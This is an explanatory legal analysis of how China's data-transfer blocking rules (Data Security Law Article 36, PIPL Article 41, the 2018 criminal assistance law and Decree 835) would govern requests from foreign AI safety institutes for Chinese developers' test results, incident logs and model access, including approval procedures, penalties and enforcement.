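# Chinese blocking rules on giving data to foreign authorities, and requests from foreign AI safety institutes

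## The three laws and the institutes that might ask for data

Three Chinese laws forbid people and organisations in China to give data or evidence to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without a Chinese authority's approval. They are the International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law of 2018 (the "criminal assistance law"), the Data Security Law of 2021 and the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. Lawyers have mostly discussed them in connection with foreign lawsuits and criminal investigations. Since 2023, however, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI models or study their risks. Some of the models these institutes want to understand come from Chinese companies.

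A foreign AI safety institute might ask a developer in Hangzhou or Beijing for the results of safety tests the developer ran on a new model, or for the record of an incident in which someone used the model to do harm. If the institute is a "judicial or law enforcement body", the developer needs approval before handing over the data. Under Article 48 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021, English translation by DigiChina), a company that hands over data without approval risks a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan and a suspension of business if the consequences are serious. If the institute is not such a body, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law do not require that approval, though China's ordinary procedures for sending data abroad may still apply. Neither law defines "judicial or law enforcement body", and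 no Chinese authority appears to have ruled publicly on whether an AI safety institute is one.

### Blocking rules and the reasons for them

Lawyers call provisions of this kind blocking statutes. China Law & Practice's *Do PRC Blocking Statutes Excuse Chinese Entities from US Discovery Obligations?* (2023) defines them broadly, as laws that one jurisdiction enacts to prevent the application of another's law. The blocking rules discussed here are a narrower kind that forbid people in a country to give information to foreign authorities without their own government's permission. They apply to whoever holds the information. The Chinese government has little power over a prosecutor in New York, but it can fine a company with offices and servers in Beijing. The threat of a fine gives the company a legal reason to refuse the prosecutor, who then has to ask the Chinese government, which can also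 refuse.

Other countries adopted blocking rules before China did. A French law of 1968 prohibits sharing economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical documents for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, except through treaty channels. Switzerland reaches a similar result through its laws on privacy, bank secrecy, business information and state sovereignty. *China Enacted Blocking Statute for International Criminal Judicial Assistance* (2019), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, groups China's criminal assistance law with these French and Swiss laws.

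The oldest argument for blocking rules is sovereignty over evidence. In many legal systems, collecting evidence is a task for judges and officials, so a foreign authority that collects it on the country's territory without consent is exercising public power there. In US discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand relevant documents to the other, the parties collect the evidence themselves, and courts expect them to retrieve documents from wherever they are. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that litigants could obtain evidence located in France without going through the Hague Evidence Convention, the treaty for such requests, despite France's blocking statute. US judges have also raised sovereignty as an argument against blocking rules. *China's New Data Security Law in U.S. Discovery Disputes*, on Transnational Litigation Blog, describes *Philips Medical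 Systems v. Buan* (2022), a trade secrets case in which a federal court in Illinois objected that a broad reading of the Data Security Law would let Chinese judges supervise American discovery and would itself infringe US sovereignty.

Blocking rules also serve as a defence against foreign investigators. Chinese and Western lawyers most often cite the example of the US CLOUD Act of March 2018. It lets US authorities use a warrant or subpoena to obtain communications that a provider stores abroad, so long as the provider is subject to US jurisdiction, as Cleary Gottlieb's *CLOUD Act Establishes Framework to Access Overseas Stored Electronic Communications* explains. The nationality of the person concerned makes no difference, and Cooley's *Localization requirements* notes that a company which ignores valid process faces civil or criminal penalties. Other countries responded with blocking statutes,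 and companies subject to both sets of laws now face contradictory orders, according to a Chinese account in Pekingnology's *On cross-border data access*. The act has little to do with AI safety testing, since it covers communications sought by investigators with a warrant or subpoena, but it does explain why Chinese officials might scrutinise any foreign government's letter asking for data.

In China, the defensive motive is described as resistance to American "long-arm jurisdiction". Pieke, Sprick and Ahl (2026), in *China's Foreign-related Rule of Law*, trace how the leadership turned in the late 2010s from complaints under international law, which it could not enforce, to domestic statutes, which it could. Chinese texts use the phrase "legal sword and shield". The friction went beyond criminal cases. For about a decade, Chinese and US regulators argued over the working papers of Chinese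 auditors whose clients had listed on American exchanges. In December 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the US audit regulator announced that they still could not get access and blamed Chinese rules on state secrets and national security, according to Ropes & Gray. China thus resisted audit inspectors as well as prosecutors, and an inspector who wants to check files is more like an AI safety institute than a prosecutor is.

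Ding (2022), in *论阻断法的实施机制及其中国实践*, a study of how blocking laws operate and how China uses them, lists four ways these laws work. They deny the foreign law any effect at home, control how private parties respond to it, give American courts a reason to hold back out of comity (respect for another country's law), and give the home state's diplomats a legal position to bargain from. The comity argument depends on foreign judges believing that the home state will punish disobedience. In 2023, however, China Law & Practice found little evidence that China enforced its blocking statutes, and Chinese litigants have therefore struggled to persuade US courts that complying with discovery would hurt them.

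Commentators disagree about whether the two laws of 2021 are blocking statutes. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Foreign Data Protection Laws* argues that older blocking statutes existed purely to frustrate US discovery, whereas the Chinese data laws protect personal data and national security across the board and so deserve more respect from foreign courts. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), who practise in China, nonetheless call Article 36 of the Data Security Law a blocking statute in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Both descriptions can be right, because Article 36 is one provision in a much wider law. No official text settles which purpose should govern Article 36, and the answer affects AI safety institutes. A polite request from an institute with no power to punish is far from what the article targets if its purpose is to resist foreign coercion, but the politeness matters much less if its purpose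 is to protect sensitive data from foreign governments.

### From the 2018 law to Decree 835

The criminal assistance law came first. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed it on 26 October 2018 by 171 votes to 1, and it took effect the same day. The dates in NPC Observer's *International Criminal Justice Assistance Law of the People's Republic of China* suggest that the law was not a response to the American CLOUD Act. The bill had appeared in legislative plans since at least 2011, and it had its first reading in December 2017, three months before the CLOUD Act was passed. Most of the law deals with ordinary cooperation between states, in both directions, such as serving documents, taking evidence, hearing witnesses, freezing assets and transferring prisoners. The blocking rule in Article 4 is a small part of the law and covers only criminal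 matters.

A similar clause in the revised Securities Law, in force since March 2020, forbids anyone to send documents on securities business out of China without the consent of the securities regulator and other relevant government departments.

The two data laws followed in 2021 and were much broader. The legislature passed the Data Security Law on 10 June, effective 1 September, and the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August, effective 1 November. Article 36 of the Data Security Law applies to data stored in mainland China, whether or not a criminal case is involved. The law defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form", which includes a spreadsheet of test scores. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law sets a parallel rule for personal information. The chapter *The Spatial Expansion of China's Digital Sovereignty* links this period of lawmaking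 to an increasingly confrontational international climate and argues that strategic interests came to matter more in how China regulates data.

The Ministry of Commerce issued the "Blocking Rules" in January 2021. Despite their name, they are mainly meant to counter foreign sanctions and have no special provision on data requests. The ministry issued its first order under them on 2 May 2026, against US sanctions on five Chinese refineries that had used Iranian oil.

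The *国务院关于涉外知识产权纠纷处理的规定* (2025), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, brings together several of these rules for foreign-related intellectual property disputes. It took effect on 1 May 2025. Under Article 12, which deals with foreigners seeking material in China, anyone who serves documents or collects evidence there must follow China's treaties and laws such as the Civil Procedure Law and the criminal assistance law. Article 13 covers people in China who send material abroad because they are taking part in intellectual property litigation there or because a foreign judicial or law enforcement body is investigating them. Before they provide evidence "or related materials", they must comply with the rules on state secrets, data security, personal information, technology exports and judicial assistance, and must obtain approval wherever one of those laws requires it.

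The provisions create no new approval requirement and name no new authority. They are limited to intellectual property, so a letter about a model's safety tests would fall outside them unless it arose from an intellectual property dispute. They are still useful as evidence that the State Council treats the regimes as cumulative, so that clearance under one does not excuse a company from the others. Article 13 covers providing material *abroad*, without specifying the recipient. Some US judges had held that discovery escapes Article 36 because the documents go to the opposing party and not to a court. That argument is harder to use against Article 13, although any approval requirement would still have to come from another law.

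The most recent instrument is Decree 835, the State Council's regulations on countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction by foreign states. It has 20 articles and took effect on publication on 13 April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). Unlike the three laws, the decree starts from whether the foreign state was entitled to make its demand, whereas Article 36 depends on who receives the data. It forbids people to help carry out measures that China regards as improper. A commentary from a state-media account, Yuyuan Tantian's *特殊时刻,两部反制新规全方位保护中国海外利益*, stresses that the decree covers data security and judicial assistance as well as trade. The decree soon became an issue in a dispute, analysed on the blog Conflict of Laws, over the European Union's demands for data from Nuctech, a Chinese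 maker of security scanners.

### What AI safety institutes do and what they may want

The term "AI safety institute" covers bodies with different names and mandates. The UK set up its institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada also have institutes. Most of these bodies rely on developers' cooperation, but the AI Office can compel model providers to supply information.

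The institutes mainly do technical work. Staff give a model difficult tasks in fields such as hacking or biology to see how much it could help an attacker, try to get around its safeguards with prompts, and observe how it behaves when it acts on a computer with little supervision. They publish some of the results and use others to advise their governments. Much of this work requires nothing from the developer except the model. For the rest, an institute may want four things from a company in China.

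An institute might ask for access to the model, which can be an ordinary account, a special connection with the safeguards switched off, or a copy of the trained parameters. Many Chinese developers publish the parameters, so anyone can download and test these open-weight models without contacting the developer. An institute has to ask when the model is unreleased, or when it wants to examine the service as the company runs it, including the filters.

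An institute may also ask for test results from the developer's own evaluations, including the prompts, scores and methods. These show what the company knew before release and save the institute from repeating expensive work. They are plainly records, and a company in Hangzhou will usually store them in China.

Incident records are more sensitive. If a model helped someone commit fraud or break into a network, the useful evidence is in logs of what the user typed and what the model did. These logs may identify people, in which case the Personal Information Protection Law applies. Police in China or elsewhere may also be interested in the same events, so an institute trying to learn from an incident could be asking for material that a prosecutor also wants.

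Finally, an institute may want answers from staff, in writing or on a call. If the documents do not explain why a safeguard failed, an engineer can do so quickly. Unlike a written answer, a conversation may not create a record, and it is less clearly covered by laws that refer to stored data, though the criminal assistance law covers testimony in criminal matters.

### The Chinese authorities involved

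Articles 36 and 41 refer only to the "competent authorities", so a developer seeking permission has to find out whom to ask. Yin and colleagues infer from sector rules that approval will involve at least one of three bodies: the relevant industry regulator, the Ministry of Justice and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

The Ministry of Justice has the strongest connection with foreign requests. It was the main drafter of the criminal assistance law, and American requests for help in criminal cases go through it under a treaty of 2000. In a published set of answers, the ministry also treated transfers to foreign courts and enforcement agencies under the data laws as a form of international judicial assistance, according to Mondaq's *When US Discovery Meets China's New Data and Privacy Laws*. Under Decree 835, the State Council's "rule-of-law department", which is this ministry,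 identifies improper foreign measures and receives applications for exemption from the ban on assisting them, according to the text reproduced in Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026).

The CAC is the main internet and data regulator. It coordinates work on network data security across government and runs the ordinary export procedures, which apply whoever the foreign recipient is. These are a security assessment for the most sensitive transfers and a standard contract or certification for others. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, describes a system with no central regulator, in which the police and the industry ministry also enforce data rules. In 2022 the CAC showed that it would punish large companies by fining the ride-hailing firm Didi about $1.2 billion for breaches of the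 data laws, though that case was not based on a transfer to a foreign authority.

The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls, countermeasures against sanctions and the 2021 Blocking Rules. An institute's request for test scores would not normally concern the ministry, but a request for unpublished model parameters or training methods might, because Chinese export controls cover certain technologies as well as goods.

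The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, is one of the authorities authorized to handle assistance under the criminal assistance law, along with the national prosecution service, the anti-corruption commission and the ministries for police and state security. The court is likely to matter to an AI safety institute only if the institute's questions have become part of a court case.

The security agencies may have more influence than these formal roles suggest. Pieke and colleagues find that the Ministry of Justice mostly prepares legislation and does technical legal work, while better-resourced party and state organs handle enforcement and national security. The Data Security Law puts the central leading body for national security in charge of overall data security policy. Even with a sympathetic official at the Ministry of Justice, a developer could still have to wait for another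 body's answer.

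## What Article 36 and Article 41 forbid

Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, the competent Chinese authority handles requests for data from foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies according to Chinese law and any treaty or agreement China has joined, or otherwise on the principle of "equality and mutual benefit". The article also bars any organisation or individual in China from giving such a body data stored in China "without the approval of the competent authority". Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law follows the same pattern. In the English version on *Article 41*, a page run by the privacy compliance company Prighter, the ban applies to a "personal information processor" and to personal information stored in China.

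Neither provision mentions a lawsuit, an investigation or a charge. The ban depends on who receives the data and where the data is stored, not on why the recipient wants it. It therefore applies equally to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body that wants test scores for research and one that wants them for a prosecution.

### Who must obey

Article 36 binds any organisation or individual "within the territory" of China. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of All Data* notes that this includes the local operations of multinational companies. On its wording, the article also covers an engineer who sends a file without telling an employer. The two public drafts of the law did not say where the data provider had to be. *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?* (Zhou, Li and Chen, 2021) suggests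 that legislators added the limit because China would struggle to punish people and companies abroad. A foreign parent company is therefore not directly subject to Article 36, but it can still be liable under Article 2 if it handles data abroad in a way that harms China's national security, its public interests or the rights of its citizens and organisations.

Article 41 binds only "processors", the Personal Information Protection Law's term for those who decide why and how to handle personal information (roughly, "controllers" in European law). An employee who forwards a user's chat log would not normally be a processor, so Article 41 would apply to the employer, while Article 36 could apply to both. Article 41 may also cover some companies that Article 36 does not, because its wording does not require the processor to be in China. The Personal Information Protection Law extends to some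 companies abroad that handle information about people in China. If such a company kept its Chinese users' records on a server in Shanghai, it could fall under Article 41 but not Article 36. This is an inference from the wording, and no Chinese authority appears to have tested it.

### Records, personal information and consent

The Data Security Law counts any record of information as data, including a handwritten laboratory notebook or a record with no commercial value. The official Chinese text, posted by Shanghai's development and reform commission, is as broad as the English translation. Jones Day reads Article 36 as applying to every type of data, not only to the sensitive categories of "important data" and "core data", which carry extra duties elsewhere in the law.

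Personal information, which Article 41 covers, is a narrower class than the data covered by Article 36. A legal update on JD Supra, a site that republishes law firms' notes, summarises the statutory definition as all information relating to an identified or identifiable person, recorded by any means, except anonymised information. Zhou and colleagues treat personal information as one type of data under the Data Security Law, so a log that identifies users would have to satisfy both articles. Anonymising the log may take it outside Article 41, but Article 36 still applies because the log is still a record.

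The ban applies even if the people concerned consent. Consent matters in ordinary exports of personal information. In a case that Shenzhen's justice bureau includes in a collection of data compliance cases, a customer surnamed Wang booked a foreign hotel through an app, then sued because the hotel group could share the booking details with recipients around the world. The Guangzhou Internet Court held that the companies did not need Wang's separate consent for transfers necessary to the booking, but did need it for a transfer to a third company for marketing. Article 41, however, makes the approval of a Chinese authority the only condition and does not mention the individual. A user's consent alone would therefore not allow a developer to send a foreign agency the record of a harmful conversation. This is probably because the approval requirement protects the state's control over dealings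 with foreign authorities, which a user cannot waive.

### Data stored in China

Both articles cover data stored in China, wherever it was created. Zhou and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Global Law Office, write that Article 36 applies if a company collects data abroad and keeps it on a server in China. They say it generally does not apply if a company generates data in China but collects and stores it directly abroad. Their example of the second case is a whistle-blowing system that a multinational's Chinese staff use but whose servers are in another country. The same logic would apply to an AI developer's evaluation results. Article 36 would not cover results that exist only on a server in Singapore, but it would cover a copy synchronised to Hangzhou.

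Corporate groups make this harder, because a foreign affiliate may be able to take the data directly from a Chinese server. Zhou and colleagues then judge the Chinese company's involvement by whether it controlled the data, knew that the affiliate would hand the data to an authority, and agreed. If the Chinese company runs the computer systems, they expect officials to assume that it was involved, since somebody had to grant access. If the foreign affiliate runs the systems and acts entirely alone, they consider the Chinese company's risk uncertain.

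Lawyers disagree about copies that left China earlier for some other reason. Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) says it is unclear whether Article 36 still applies if a foreign law enforcement body later requests such a copy. WilmerHale's *China's Draft Data Security Law Would Penalize Unauthorized Data Export* (2021), written about the second draft, was less strict. It noted that a Chinese subsidiary may routinely and lawfully share data within its group, so the foreign head office has at least some material to give an investigator. Zhou and colleagues take a stricter view. They say that if there was any sign that a foreign authority would become involved, a Chinese company needs approval before giving that authority the data, even after the data has left the country. The wording supports WilmerHale's view where the head office received its copy long before and for ordinary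 business reasons, because that copy is not stored in China. It gives much less support where a company sends data to its head office so that the head office can pass it to a foreign authority a few days later.

It is unclear whether the two articles cover data in Hong Kong. WilmerHale read the second draft as covering data in Hong Kong and Macau because it referred to China's territory without excluding them, and the final text does not exclude them either. But according to JD Supra, Chinese practice treats Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as "foreign" for these purposes, and lawyers generally count the Hong Kong police as a foreign law enforcement agency. On that approach, the articles do not cover data on a server in Hong Kong, and a company in Shenzhen needs approval before giving data to the Hong Kong police.

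### What it means to "provide" data

Neither article defines "provide". The nearest official guidance is *汽车数据出境安全指引（2025 版）* (2025), a draft guide to ordinary data exports in the car industry. It counts data that remains on a server in China as exported when a foreign organisation or person queries, retrieves or downloads it. The guide does not interpret Article 36, but it would be strange if remote access counted as exporting data and not as providing it. If a developer gave a foreign agency a login to its internal test database, officials would probably treat that like emailing the agency a file.

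It is less certain that the rules forbid passing data through a third party. Jones Day and some US judges doubt that Article 36 covers documents given to a private opponent in a foreign lawsuit. Zhou and colleagues think a Chinese company probably breaks the rule if it gives data to a foreign authority through its own foreign affiliate. Giving data to a private laboratory that tests models for a government would fall somewhere between these cases, and whether the developer knew where the data was going would probably matter most.

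Article 36 may not cover publication. The Data Security Law lists "provision" and "disclosure" as separate kinds of data handling, and Article 36 forbids only providing data to particular recipients. A developer that posts a safety report on its website for anyone to read could therefore reasonably argue that it has disclosed the report, not provided it to a foreign official who later downloads it. No authority appears to have endorsed this argument, and it would not exempt the developer from other restrictions on publication.

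### Volunteering data without a request

The most important change in the drafting of Article 36 was that its ban no longer depends on a foreign request. The first draft, published in July 2020, dealt with requests from foreign law enforcement agencies. The second draft, of April 2021, added requests from judicial agencies. In WilmerHale's translation, the ban applied where a foreign agency "requires access to data stored in the PRC". The final law of 10 June 2021 dropped that condition from the ban. Zhou and colleagues conclude that companies now also need approval to hand over data on their own initiative, citing the examples of a company that reports its own suspected bribery to US investigators and one that files financial information with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

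Article 36 appears to cover data that a company volunteers, although it still opens with foreign requests and could be read as only barring data holders from answering them without government approval. An earlier draft limited the ban in exactly that way, and legislators changed it within six weeks. The Ministry of Justice also took the wider view in June 2022. JD Supra reports that the ministry's answers to frequently asked questions on judicial assistance in civil and commercial matters required the same steps before a transfer whether a party volunteered evidence or a foreign court had asked for it. The ministry later removed those answers from its website. It published answers under the same title in March 2023, so the removal may have been just an update, but companies can no longer point to a current official page. The cautious conclusion for a developer is that sending an unprompted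 incident report to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body is no safer than answering a request from one.

The final text also moved the reference to treaties. The second draft attached it to the ban and allowed treaty provisions to be followed where they existed. In the final Article 36, treaties appear only in the part about how the Chinese authority handles requests. A company that believes a treaty permits a transfer therefore has less ground for making it without asking the authority first.

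### Whether small or harmless transfers need approval

Neither article sets a minimum quantity or sensitivity. JD Supra describes practitioners who conclude that a single email or photograph needs approval if it is going to a foreign court. The wording of the Data Security Law supports them. Article 36 refers simply to data, although the legislators had expressly limited Article 31, on ordinary exports, to important data.

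The Ministry of Justice has reportedly been more lenient in private. According to a law firm's update on JD Supra, the ministry indicated in reply to enquiries that evidence could in principle leave China without review if it contained no important data and did not meet the personal information conditions for a CAC security assessment. Under the CAC's 2022 rules, those conditions covered operators of critical infrastructure, companies that had processed the personal information of more than a million people, and companies that, since the start of the previous year, had sent abroad the personal information of more than 100,000 people or the sensitive personal information of more than 10,000. An ordinary set of litigation documents could often leave without review on this basis. The same firm had a case in which the ministry required approval for giving important data to an arbitral tribunal,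 which is at least consistent with a focus on sensitive material.

A company would be unwise to rely heavily on this position. JD Supra found no legal document that confirms it and warns of the resulting risk. The ministry gave its view on evidence for legal proceedings, but a government agency studying AI models would usually not be conducting any proceedings. The main thresholds for a security assessment have also changed. Since March 2024 they have been a million people, or 10,000 where the information is sensitive, counted from 1 January of the current year, according to China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026). It is unknown whether the ministry's informal exemption changed with them. An informal answer from the Ministry of Justice might not bind the police or an industry regulator.

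The industry ministry, which supervises manufacturing and telecommunications, takes a different approach in its draft penalty guide *工业和信息化领域数据安全行政处罚裁量指引（试行）*, using quantities to decide how serious a breach is. Gong, in *MIIT Seeks Comments on Proposed Data Security Enforcement Rules*, dates the draft to 23 November 2023, and no final version appears to have followed. An incident involving up to 10 million ordinary records can count as minor, one above 10 million or involving important data as more serious, and one above 100 million as grave. The ministry's drafting note also lists the duration of the harm, the financial loss and the number of companies affected as factors. Small transfers are still breaches under this scheme, but officials may let them go without a penalty, so a company that had sent one harmless report could hope for leniency.

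### Penalties

The first draft of the Data Security Law contained no penalty for giving data to a foreign authority. The second draft introduced fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan for the company and 20,000 to 200,000 yuan for the staff responsible, according to WilmerHale. Duan, Cai and Hu of the law firm Han Kun note in *开启数据安全治理新篇章* (2021) that the final text raised the maximums sharply for cases with serious consequences. For less serious cases, it halved the proposed fines on individuals.

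The Personal Information Protection Law has no penalty specific to Article 41. Its general penalty provision, Article 66, applies to anyone who handles personal information in breach of the law. The Beijing police list the penalty figures from Article 66 and the Data Security Law in *北京市公安局网络安全管理行政处罚裁量基准*, a set of benchmarks for officers that cites rules in force since January 2025.

| Provision | Company | Individuals responsible | Further measures |
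|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 48: basic level | Warning and possible fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan | Possible fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None listed |
| Data Security Law, Article 48: serious consequences | 1 million to 5 million yuan | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | Suspension of business, loss of permits or business licence |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 66: basic level | Order to correct, warning, confiscation of illegal gains; up to 1 million yuan for refusing to correct | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if the company refuses to correct | Suspension of the offending app |
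| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 66: serious circumstances | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover | 100,000 to 1 million yuan | Suspension of business, loss of licence, temporary ban from senior posts |

A large developer faces its main financial risk under the Personal Information Protection Law, because only that law links the fine to turnover. The Data Security Law is harsher in one way, since officials can fine a company for a first breach of Article 36 without giving it a chance to correct the problem. Its Article 52 also allows civil claims by people harmed by a breach, and prosecution if the conduct is a crime. The law does not define "serious consequences", but Zhou and colleagues expect them to involve national security or the public interest. They say the people at risk of a personal fine include IT managers, data protection officers, heads of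 legal or compliance, and the executive who makes the final decision.

The Beijing benchmarks give some idea of how seriously the police regard a breach. They sort offences into three classes and put unapproved transfers under Article 36 in class C, for conduct that does little harm to society in itself. Refusing to give data to the Chinese police is in class A, for serious harm, even though the maximum fine is lower. Class C does not reduce the statutory range, so a fine of 5 million yuan remains possible. The benchmarks list no separate offence under Article 41. They also bar a second fine for the same act and, in most cases, any penalty for a breach that goes undiscovered for two years.

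Under the industry ministry's draft, a minor breach of Article 36 that was promptly corrected and caused no harm would bring only an order to correct it. At the next level, a company that removed the harm and corrected the breach early would face a warning and a fine of no more than 100,000 yuan. Fines for breaches with serious consequences would start at 1 million yuan, or at 2 million if the harm lasted long or spread across industries or regions. Both the draft and the Beijing benchmarks list coercion as a ground for leniency, but neither specifies whether a lawful order from a foreign government counts. That argument would probably be difficult to make against a blocking rule.

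### The enforcement record

No Chinese authority appears to have published a penalty under Article 36 or Article 41 in the five years since the laws took effect. *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection* (Luo, 2026) surveys the year's cases and identifies three priorities: cross-border transfers of personal information, data collection by apps, and security incidents. None of the cases concerns data given to a foreign authority. Jones Day reported in 2021 that regulators were investigating a major Chinese technology company partly over data it had provided to foreign authorities. That investigation began before either article was in force, and its details match the case of Didi, which was eventually fined on other grounds.

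The lack of public enforcement cases is weak evidence that companies can ignore the rules. Regulators publish only selected cases, often without naming the company, and might prefer to settle matters involving a foreign government quietly. Companies may also be avoiding violations by refusing foreign requests or asking for permission. Zhou and colleagues observed that enforcement of the criminal assistance law had relied on companies coming forward, and in 2021 they expected the new penalties to produce more visible cases. On the public record, that has not happened for Article 36.

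Chinese regulators have begun to punish violations of the rules on ordinary data exports. DLA Piper's *China's data regulator means business* (2026) describes the export regime as having been for years "long on rules but short on consequences". On 13 June 2026, Shanghai's internet regulator announced a fine of 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, against the travel company Ctrip for illegally sending personal information abroad. China Briefing calls this the highest fine so far for an export violation. MLex's *China's first public-data export fine signals tough cross-border enforcement* (2026) calls it the first publicly disclosed one, though Luo mentions a hotel management company that the same regulator fined earlier in the year.

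Commentators differ on what Ctrip did wrong. Luo writes that the company had a security assessment approval from the CAC but did not fully comply with it. MLex's *China's Ctrip fined $1.47 mln over illegal cross-border personal-data violations* (2026) summarises the regulator's statement as describing a failure to carry out the assessment at all. China Briefing notes that the notice specified only a failure to "implement data export security assessment requirements", which fits either account. The fine is ten times the basic maximum under Article 66, so the regulator must have treated the circumstances as serious, even though Ctrip cooperated and corrected the problem. It is also twice the maximum fine for a company under Article 48 for giving data to a foreign authority.

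Luo infers from two smaller Shanghai cases that regulators may see defying an express refusal as worse than failing to apply. The hotel management company had applied for a security assessment, and the CAC had approved the transfer except for certain data fields that it considered unnecessary. The company sent those fields anyway and was fined. A property management company had exported guests' accommodation and financial details without using any of the required procedures, and it received only a warning and an order to correct the breach. If officials took the same view of Article 36, a developer that sent data after being refused approval would be in a worse position than one that never applied.

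Fines under the Data Security Law have been modest. In April 2026, the internet regulator in Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province, fined a technology company 50,000 yuan after hackers used a weak password to steal data. MLex's *Tech company, executive in China's Hunan fined over data security lapses* (2026) reports that in January, authorities in Hunan fined another technology company 300,000 yuan and one of its executives 30,000 yuan, partly for subcontracting data processing without the client's consent. That case arose under the related rules on network data security. These fines are small for a large AI company, but the Hunan case shows that regulators do use their power to punish individuals.

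An unapproved transfer to a foreign agency is also hard to detect, since it may be a single encrypted message, but new police powers could make detection easier. The Ministry of Public Security issued inspection measures on 7 August 2026 that took effect on 1 October. ChinaTechNews' *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (2026) explains that the measures replace 2018 rules on internet safety and extend police inspections to companies that process data or personal information. Companies that send data across borders face mandatory checks of their data classification, algorithm safety and international user logs, and must be able to help the police trace data flows out of the country. City-level police may remotely test corporate systems that are not designated critical infrastructure, including by scanning for weaknesses, attempting to break in and auditing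 algorithms.

These measures make an inspector more likely to find a transfer of data to a foreign authority in a company's logs, but they do not create a new offence of making one. It is too early to know how police will use them. In Beijing, where many AI developers have their headquarters, the police already have a scale of fines for such transfers under Article 36.

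## The criminal assistance law and its review of evidence leaving China

The criminal assistance law applies only when the material is for a criminal case, whereas Articles 36 and 41 apply because of who receives the data. The law's rules on getting permission are also more detailed, and specify which office to write to, which documents to send and a deadline for the answer.

### What Article 4 forbids

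Article 4 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on International Mutual Legal Assistance* (2018, English text from China Daily) contains two bans. Without Chinese approval, no foreign body or individual may conduct criminal proceedings in China, and no one in China may give a foreign state evidence or other assistance covered by the law. If an American detective flew to Hangzhou and interviewed an engineer about a hacking case without approval, the detective would break the first ban and the engineer the second. Li, Ma and Tang write in *A Look at China's New Criminal Judicial Assistance Law* (2018) that private investigators also need approval. They note that private people and firms often take part in criminal investigations in the United States and Britain.

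Under Article 2, the law covers assistance in the "inspection, investigation, prosecution, trial, execution and other activities of criminal cases", where "execution" means enforcing the outcome. Article 25, in the text on China Daily, lists the kinds of evidence, including testimony, documents, records, electronic data and expert opinions. For an AI developer, these would include a user's chat logs, an engineer's account of why a safeguard failed and a specialist's opinion on how the model behaved.

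In criminal matters, Article 4 is broader than Article 36 of the Data Security Law. It covers evidence given to "a foreign state", so the recipient need not be a court or a police force. It also applies wherever the evidence is held, as long as the person providing it is in China. On that wording, an engineer in Beijing who sent foreign prosecutors logs from a server in Singapore would need approval under Article 4, though probably not under Article 36.

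The law had two different aims, according to the legislative record. When the legislature first considered the draft in December 2017, the chair of its Foreign Affairs Committee, Fu Ying, presented it as a way to fight transnational crime and hunt corrupt fugitives, according to Xinhua's *Draft law highlights int'l cooperation in hunting corrupt fugitives* (2017). A second legislative committee described another purpose for the bans in Article 4 in its report on the draft, which NPC Observer dates to 22 October 2018, four days before the vote. As Li and colleagues summarise the report, the committee wanted to stop foreign law enforcement authorities from directly approaching Chinese institutions and individuals without approval, and to curb the extraterritorial reach of foreign courts and governments. The press release that accompanied the law mentioned both aims, which Li and colleagues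 call paradoxical.

The complaint about direct requests has continued. Sun Ang, a Chinese ambassador writing in a personal capacity, objects that US courts bypassed the criminal assistance treaty between China and the United States and used domestic law to compel evidence from three Chinese banks.

### The 2024 provisions and the Review Office

For more than five years after the law took effect, a company that wanted permission could not easily tell whom to ask. Article 6 names five competent authorities "and other departments", but the law did not explain which of them would deal with a private applicant. On 22 April 2024, seven state bodies, not including the CAC, issued trial provisions to fill this gap. Liao's *China Issues New Provisions on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* lists the seven as the five authorities named in Article 6 and the ministries of foreign affairs and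 justice.

The provisions created a joint working mechanism with members from the authorities that exchange requests with foreign governments and those that decide on them. Its office, the Review Office, is under the Ministry of Justice. A company therefore writes to that one office, even if the police or the Ministry of State Security helps decide the answer.

How evidence can lawfully leave China depends on whether a foreign government requests it through official channels, a foreign authority writes directly to the company, or the company initiates the transfer.

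### A formal request between states

A foreign government normally sends its request to the Chinese authority named in the relevant treaty, usually the Ministry of Justice. According to Liao, more than 60 states have a criminal assistance treaty with China. A state without one must use diplomatic channels and promise to help China in return. American requests come from the Attorney General or someone the Attorney General designates, according to Ropes & Gray. CAISI, the American institute, therefore could not make a formal request itself.

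Under Article 13 of the law, the request must identify the requesting body, the nature of the case, the people involved, the alleged facts and the applicable law. It must also explain how the evidence relates to the case and include a Chinese translation. The Ministry of Justice checks the form of the request and passes it to a competent authority, such as the Ministry of Public Security, which decides whether to help. If that authority agrees, it assigns an agency to collect the evidence, and the company must then cooperate.

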